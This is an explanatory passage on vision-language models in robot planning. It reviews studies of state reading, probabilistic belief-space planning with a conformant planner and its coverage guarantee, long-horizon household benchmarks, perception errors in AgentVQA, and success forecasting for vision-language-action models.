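### Planning without the image

Merler and colleagues then replaced every image with a blank one and left the text unchanged. They did this with one model, InternVL3.5 38B.

| Tasks | Direct planning, real images | Direct planning, blank images | State reading, real images | State reading, blank images |
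|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks, simple | 40% | 12% | 100% | 0% |
| Blocks, medium | 8% | 0% | 88% | 0% |
| Blocks, hard | 0% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Household, simple | 44% | 64% | 8% | 0% |
| Household, medium | 8% | 8% | 4% | 0% |
| Household, hard | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Direct planning solved 24% of the household tasks with or without images. The text names the objects, describes the hidden ones and reports which actions failed, and a model can often infer the rest from general knowledge of homes. For example, the robot has to go to a window before closing it, whatever the image shows. The household comparison is therefore partly between a system that needs vision and one that can succeed without it. The images may still have helped, since success on the hard tasks fell from five of 25 to none without them. Each figure comes from a single run of 25 tasks, so the differences between levels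 could be partly due to chance.

Which arrangement works better also depends on the model. In *SYMBOLIZER*, Azirar, Ajanovic and Blum (2026) reran both arrangements with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small, inexpensive model. Direct planning solved 77% of the block tasks and state reading solved 33%. On the household tasks, direct planning solved 3% and state reading solved 31%. Both rankings are the opposite of the original ones, which had held for GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and the open models.

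### Reading the whole scene at once

Azirar and colleagues also propose having the VLM describe the state in lists rather than answer dozens of separate questions. The VLM first lists the objects in the scene and their types. It then lists the facts that hold, and the software blocks any output that names an unlisted object or puts an object in the wrong position, such as a column on top of a block. The prompt includes up to ten examples of finished lists.

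One planner needs no descriptions of the actions. A simulator computes the state that each possible action would lead to, and the search prefers states that satisfy more of the goal. On the ViPlan tasks, with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reading the state, it solved 100%, 100% and 76% of the simple, medium and hard block tasks, and 92%, 88% and 40% of the household tasks. It matched or beat the best earlier result at every level.

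The VLM read the household states from written descriptions, so the household figures are not evidence about vision. The simulator also helps the planner by supplying correct outcomes for every action the search considers, so a faulty model of the actions cannot add to the errors in the VLM's readings.

On other tasks, where the planner did use action descriptions, small reading errors again caused large losses. Azirar and colleagues scored readings by F1, which combines the share of listed facts that are true with the share of true facts that the model lists. In a simple two-dimensional block world, the open model Mistral Small scored 0.97 on facts and 0.89 on goals, and the planner solved 32% of the problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.00 on both, and the planner solved all the problems. Both Gemini models read photographs of real blocks perfectly, but their fact scores fell to 0.85 and 0.70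 in a cluttered simulated kitchen.

### One plan for several possible readings

All of these systems treat each answer as certain. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (Azran, Navat and Keren, 2026) introduces Robust Vision-Language Planning, which keeps the VLM's uncertainty. The method starts from the probabilities that a VLM computes for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) before it writes one.

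For each fact, the method compares the probabilities of three answers: "true", "false" and "null", which means that the image does not contain enough information. If "null" is the most likely, the method sets p, the probability that the fact is true, to 0.5. Otherwise

p = P("true") / (P("true") + P("false")).

The "null" answer is there because VLMs mostly train on questions whose answers are in the image. A question about a bowl inside a closed cabinet is unlike most of those, and the model may answer it with unjustified confidence.

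The robot keeps a belief β for each fact and updates it after every image by

logit(new β) = logit(old β) + logit(p), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

This multiplies the odds, as in the belief updates for the crossing robot. If the belief that the robot is holding a book is 0.7 and the next image gives p = 0.6, the odds become 2.33 × 1.5 = 3.5 and the belief becomes 0.78. A "null" answer has a logit of zero and leaves the belief unchanged.

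The probability of a state is the product of the probabilities of its facts. States that break a known rule, such as the robot holding two objects at once, get probability zero. The method then collects the most likely states until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold θ. Suppose the beliefs are 0.7 that the book is in the robot's hand, 0.6 that the bowl is in the cabinet and 0.9 that the cabinet is closed, and θ is 0.85.

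| Book in hand | Bowl in cabinet | Cabinet closed | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.252 | 0.630 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.162 | 0.792 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.108 | 0.900 |
| The four states with an open cabinet | | | 0.100 | 1.000 |

The set contains the first four states. A planner that relied on the most likely answers would plan only for the first state, which has a probability of 38%.

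Finally, a conformant planner looks for a fixed sequence of actions that reaches the goal from every state in the set. To bring a bowl to the sink, for example, the robot goes to the cabinet and opens it before going to the bowl, which works whether or not the bowl is inside. If the robot might already be holding a book, it first tries to put the book on the shelf, then goes to the book, grasps it and puts it on the shelf. If no plan works for the whole set, the method lowers θ until one exists.

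While the plan runs, the robot keeps updating its belief. It replans if the set's total probability falls below θ, if an action's preconditions no longer hold in every state of the set, or if the plan ends without reaching the goal.

### The guarantee and its accuracy condition

A plan for the whole set works from the true state, according to the action model, if the set contains the true state. Azran and colleagues prove that it does whenever

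Σ | β(f) − truth(f) | < θ,

where the sum runs over all facts f, and truth(f) is 1 for a true fact and 0 for a false one. The proof is short:

1. The product of the facts' probabilities gives the true state a probability of at least 1 minus the sum of the errors. Ruling out impossible states can only raise it.
2. If the sum is below θ, the true state's probability is therefore above 1 − θ.
3. All the states outside the set share a probability of at most 1 − θ, so the true state cannot be one of them.

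The condition is strict. With 20 facts and a 95% belief in the correct value of each, the errors add up to 1.0, and no threshold satisfies the condition. One confident mistake is enough to violate it, since a 2% belief in a true fact adds 0.98 to the sum. The set can still include the true state when the condition fails. For example, if the fourth row of the table is the true state, the errors add up to 1.4, well above 0.85, but the set includes that state.

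Azran and colleagues also prove that, while the state stays the same, enough images will satisfy the condition. They assume that the VLM is "weakly calibrated", meaning that whenever a fact is visible, the probability of the correct answer exceeds that of the wrong one by at least γ. If each fact is visible in at least a share ρ of the images, the number of images needed is at most about

(ln |F| − ln θ) / (ρ ln((1 + γ) / (1 − γ))),

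where |F| is the number of facts. For 20 facts, θ = 0.9, ρ = 0.25 and γ = 0.2, that is 31 images.

Weak calibration requires the more likely answer to be correct in every image that shows the fact. A VLM calibrated in the usual sense, as defined by Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, would fail this condition because it would be wrong in 40% of the cases where it gave an answer a probability of 60%. If a fact is true but the same misleading view gives it a probability of 30% five times in a row, belief in the fact falls from 50% to 1.4%. More images then make the error worse, as they did for the shadowed crossing.

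### Results against deterministic reading

Azran and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 on ViPlan's household tasks, but without the simulator's information about hidden objects. All three systems in the table used GPT-4.1.

| | VLM plans directly | VLM reads one state | Robust Vision-Language Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple tasks solved (15) | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
| Medium tasks solved (14) | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
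| Hard tasks solved (9) | 33.3% | 0% | 66.7% |
| First plan valid, simple | 46.7% | 40.0% | 66.7% |
| First plan valid, medium | 0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| First plan valid, hard | 11.1% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Planner calls per hard task | 17.4 | 10.3 | 1.9 |

Overall, the new method solved 27 of the 38 tasks, while deterministic reading solved nine and direct planning solved seven. These differences are too large to be chance alone. The 38 tasks are about half of the original 75, because Azran and colleagues left out the task types on which the conformant planning software sometimes ran forever. They didn't choose tasks based on whether the robot succeeded, but a user would count a task as a failure if the software never finished. If the method failed on all the omitted tasks, it would have solved 36% of the 75.

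The source of the gain is also unclear. On medium and hard tasks, the method's first plan was valid no more often than the plan from a single reading, so the advantage must have come later in the run. It could have come from the memory of earlier images, the plans that cover several states, or the less frequent replanning, but the experiment did not test these separately.

The test also suggests how much the hidden information had helped direct planning. GPT-4.1 solved 88% of the simple household tasks when the simulator described what was out of sight, compared with 20% here, though the two tests also differ in other ways, such as the choice of tasks.

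### Independence and token probabilities

Multiplying the probabilities of separate facts assumes that their errors are independent. Azran and colleagues note that unmodeled correlations may enlarge the set and make the plans more cautious. Such correlations can also make the set miss the true state. Suppose a bowl and a plate each have a believed probability of 0.9 of being in the cabinet, and the household always puts the two away together. The true probabilities are then 90% for both being there and 10% for neither. The product rule gives 81% for both, 9% for each of the two mixed cases and 1% for neither. With θ = 0.95, the set includes the two mixed cases, which never occur, and leaves out "neither". The planner computes a coverage of 99%, but the real coverage is 90%.

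The update over time treats each image as fresh evidence, which is wrong when the VLM repeats an error. It also counts the prior more than once. If a VLM favours "true" for "Is the bowl in the cabinet?" because bowls are usually kept there, that expectation enters the estimate again with every image. The "null" answer protects against this only when it is the most likely of the three. With probabilities of 0.46 for "true", 0.06 for "false" and 0.48 for "null", the image does not change the estimate. If the values for "true" and "null" are swapped, the method discards "null" and uses p = 0.48 / (0.48 + 0.06) = 0.89.

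The quality of the token probabilities therefore matters, but Azran and colleagues do not report how often answers with a given probability were right. Their set of states resembles a prediction set, except that θ is a sum of the model's own probabilities and not a coverage level measured on test images. If the VLM assigns 99% probability to answers that are right 90% of the time, the set will usually be too small. A designer could fit a temperature or a conformal threshold to labelled questions for each type of fact, but this requires the kind of labelling that VLMs were supposed to make unnecessary.

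### Long household tasks

An explicit belief did not help in a larger test of a different kind. Muriki, Aravindan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Robot Planning under Uncertainty*, ran 1,350 episodes of seven simulated household tasks, such as cleaning two glasses, filling them and setting a table. They varied what the robot remembered about the home (accurate, incomplete or outdated) and what it found there, such as hidden, missing or substitute objects. All three planners used the model GPT-5.6 Luna:

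- ReAct has the VLM write a short rationale and choose the next action from the latest image, the robot's current map and its history.
- VLM-TAMP has the VLM set intermediate goals, and a classical planner finds the actions.
- Tru-POMDP has a language model propose hypotheses about the goal and the places of unseen objects, keeps a probability for each, and searches for actions over this belief.

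| | ReAct | VLM-TAMP | Tru-POMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Episodes with every requirement met | 45% | 32% | 33% |
| Average share of requirements met | 72% | 51% | 56% |
| Episodes with an action whose preconditions did not hold | 46.0% | 13.8% | 23.1% |
| Episodes with repeated actions | 2.4% | 30.2% | 41.1% |

VLM-TAMP attempted the fewest impossible actions, which was the purpose of its classical planner. But it sometimes stopped after finishing its list of intermediate goals, without checking whether the whole task was done. Tru-POMDP often explored places it already had accurate information about. In 17.8% of its episodes, the language model produced no usable hypothesis and the robot stopped before doing anything. Excluding those episodes, Tru-POMDP's success rate would be about 40%, still below ReAct's rate across all episodes.

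This does not contradict the results of Azran and colleagues, because their belief covers facts that the VLM may have misread in an image, while Tru-POMDP builds its belief from written descriptions of the scene. Muriki and colleagues tested their own adaptations of the three planners, so some of the failures may come from the adaptations. Still, their study shows that a belief's usefulness is limited by the hypotheses in it and the rule for when to stop looking.

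ReAct also struggled with uncertainty. On a score that combines completed requirements with efficiency, it fell from 0.71 with accurate memory to 0.52 with outdated memory. Its performance dropped by 18.8 percentage points when the target objects were hidden in closed containers. When an object was missing entirely, ReAct sometimes returned to places it had already searched.

### Where current models go wrong

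Gupta, Konan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVQA*, looked at whether such failures begin in perception or in planning. They selected 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 23 existing datasets, 200 for each of five settings: websites and phone apps, first-person video, games, spatial planning and robotics. Of the 22 models they tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash did best, with 58.5% correct. Websites and apps were the hardest setting, where the average model got 29% of the questions right, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The best model in that setting, GPT-5.6 Sol with extended reasoning, got 47%.

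They then sorted a sample of the wrong answers of Gemini 3.1 Pro by cause.

| Setting | Most common cause | Share of analysed errors |
|---|---|---|
| Websites and apps | Locating the wrong interface element | 78% |
| Games | Misreading the state of the game | 71% |
| Robotics | Confusing spatial relations | 65% |
| Spatial planning | Misjudging what another viewpoint would show | 62% |
| First-person video | Misperceiving motion | 39% |

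The model rarely misunderstood the task or chose an answer that did not match its own reasoning. When a web agent fails, it usually picks the right button but clicks in the wrong place, a perception error that immediately leads to a wrong action.

These shares are uncertain because Gemini itself did most of the sorting, using the model's explanations of its answers, and people checked only 100 cases. Reasoning also seems to affect what looks like perception. With the same images, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 16% of the website and app questions correctly with extended reasoning off and 47% with it on. The curators had removed questions that were too easy, so the scores understate how often a model reads an ordinary screen correctly. The division of errors is probably a better guide to newer models than the scores are.

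Memory also helped on two datasets of phone and app tasks, where removing the list of earlier actions lowered the average accuracy of five models by about ten percentage points.

### Models that report no state

Vision-language-action models map images and an instruction directly to motor commands. They don't output facts about the state that an engineer could check, so there is no confusion matrix and no belief about the state to calibrate. The engineer can still compare a forecast of whether the robot will complete its task with the outcome of each run.

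Such a forecast changes as the run goes on. Let V(hₜ) be the forecast chance of success after the images and actions hₜ up to step t. If the forecasts are correct, then

V(hₜ) = average of V(hₜ₊₁),

where the average runs over everything that could happen next under the robot's policy, and the last forecast is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. This is the equation for the value of a policy whose only reward is 1 for success.

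For example, suppose the crossing robot looks until one label leads by two, and a run succeeds if the robot chooses correctly between going and detouring. The chance of success is 98.8% at the start. It rises to 99.6% if the first label is "clear" (probability 0.74) and falls to 96.5% if it is "blocked" (probability 0.26), and 0.74 × 99.6% + 0.26 × 96.5% = 98.8%. A forecast that stayed at 98.8% after either label would still be right on average over all runs, but it would be too high for runs that start with "blocked".

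Temporal difference calibration, a method from 2026, uses this relation to correct the forecasts. Instead of comparing every forecast only with the final outcome, temporal difference learning moves each one towards the forecast that follows it:

V(hₜ) ← V(hₜ) + η [V(hₜ₊₁) − V(hₜ)],

where η is a small step size. A run therefore provides a correction at every step, even before it ends.

A robot can use a calibrated forecast of its success to decide when to stop or ask for help. The forecast holds only for the policy that produced the runs, so it goes out of date when the robot is retrained. It also does not show which part of the scene the model has misread. A robot with a 60% chance of success may have mistaken a closed cabinet for an open one or be about to drop a cup, and a planner cannot tell from the forecast alone whether another image would help.
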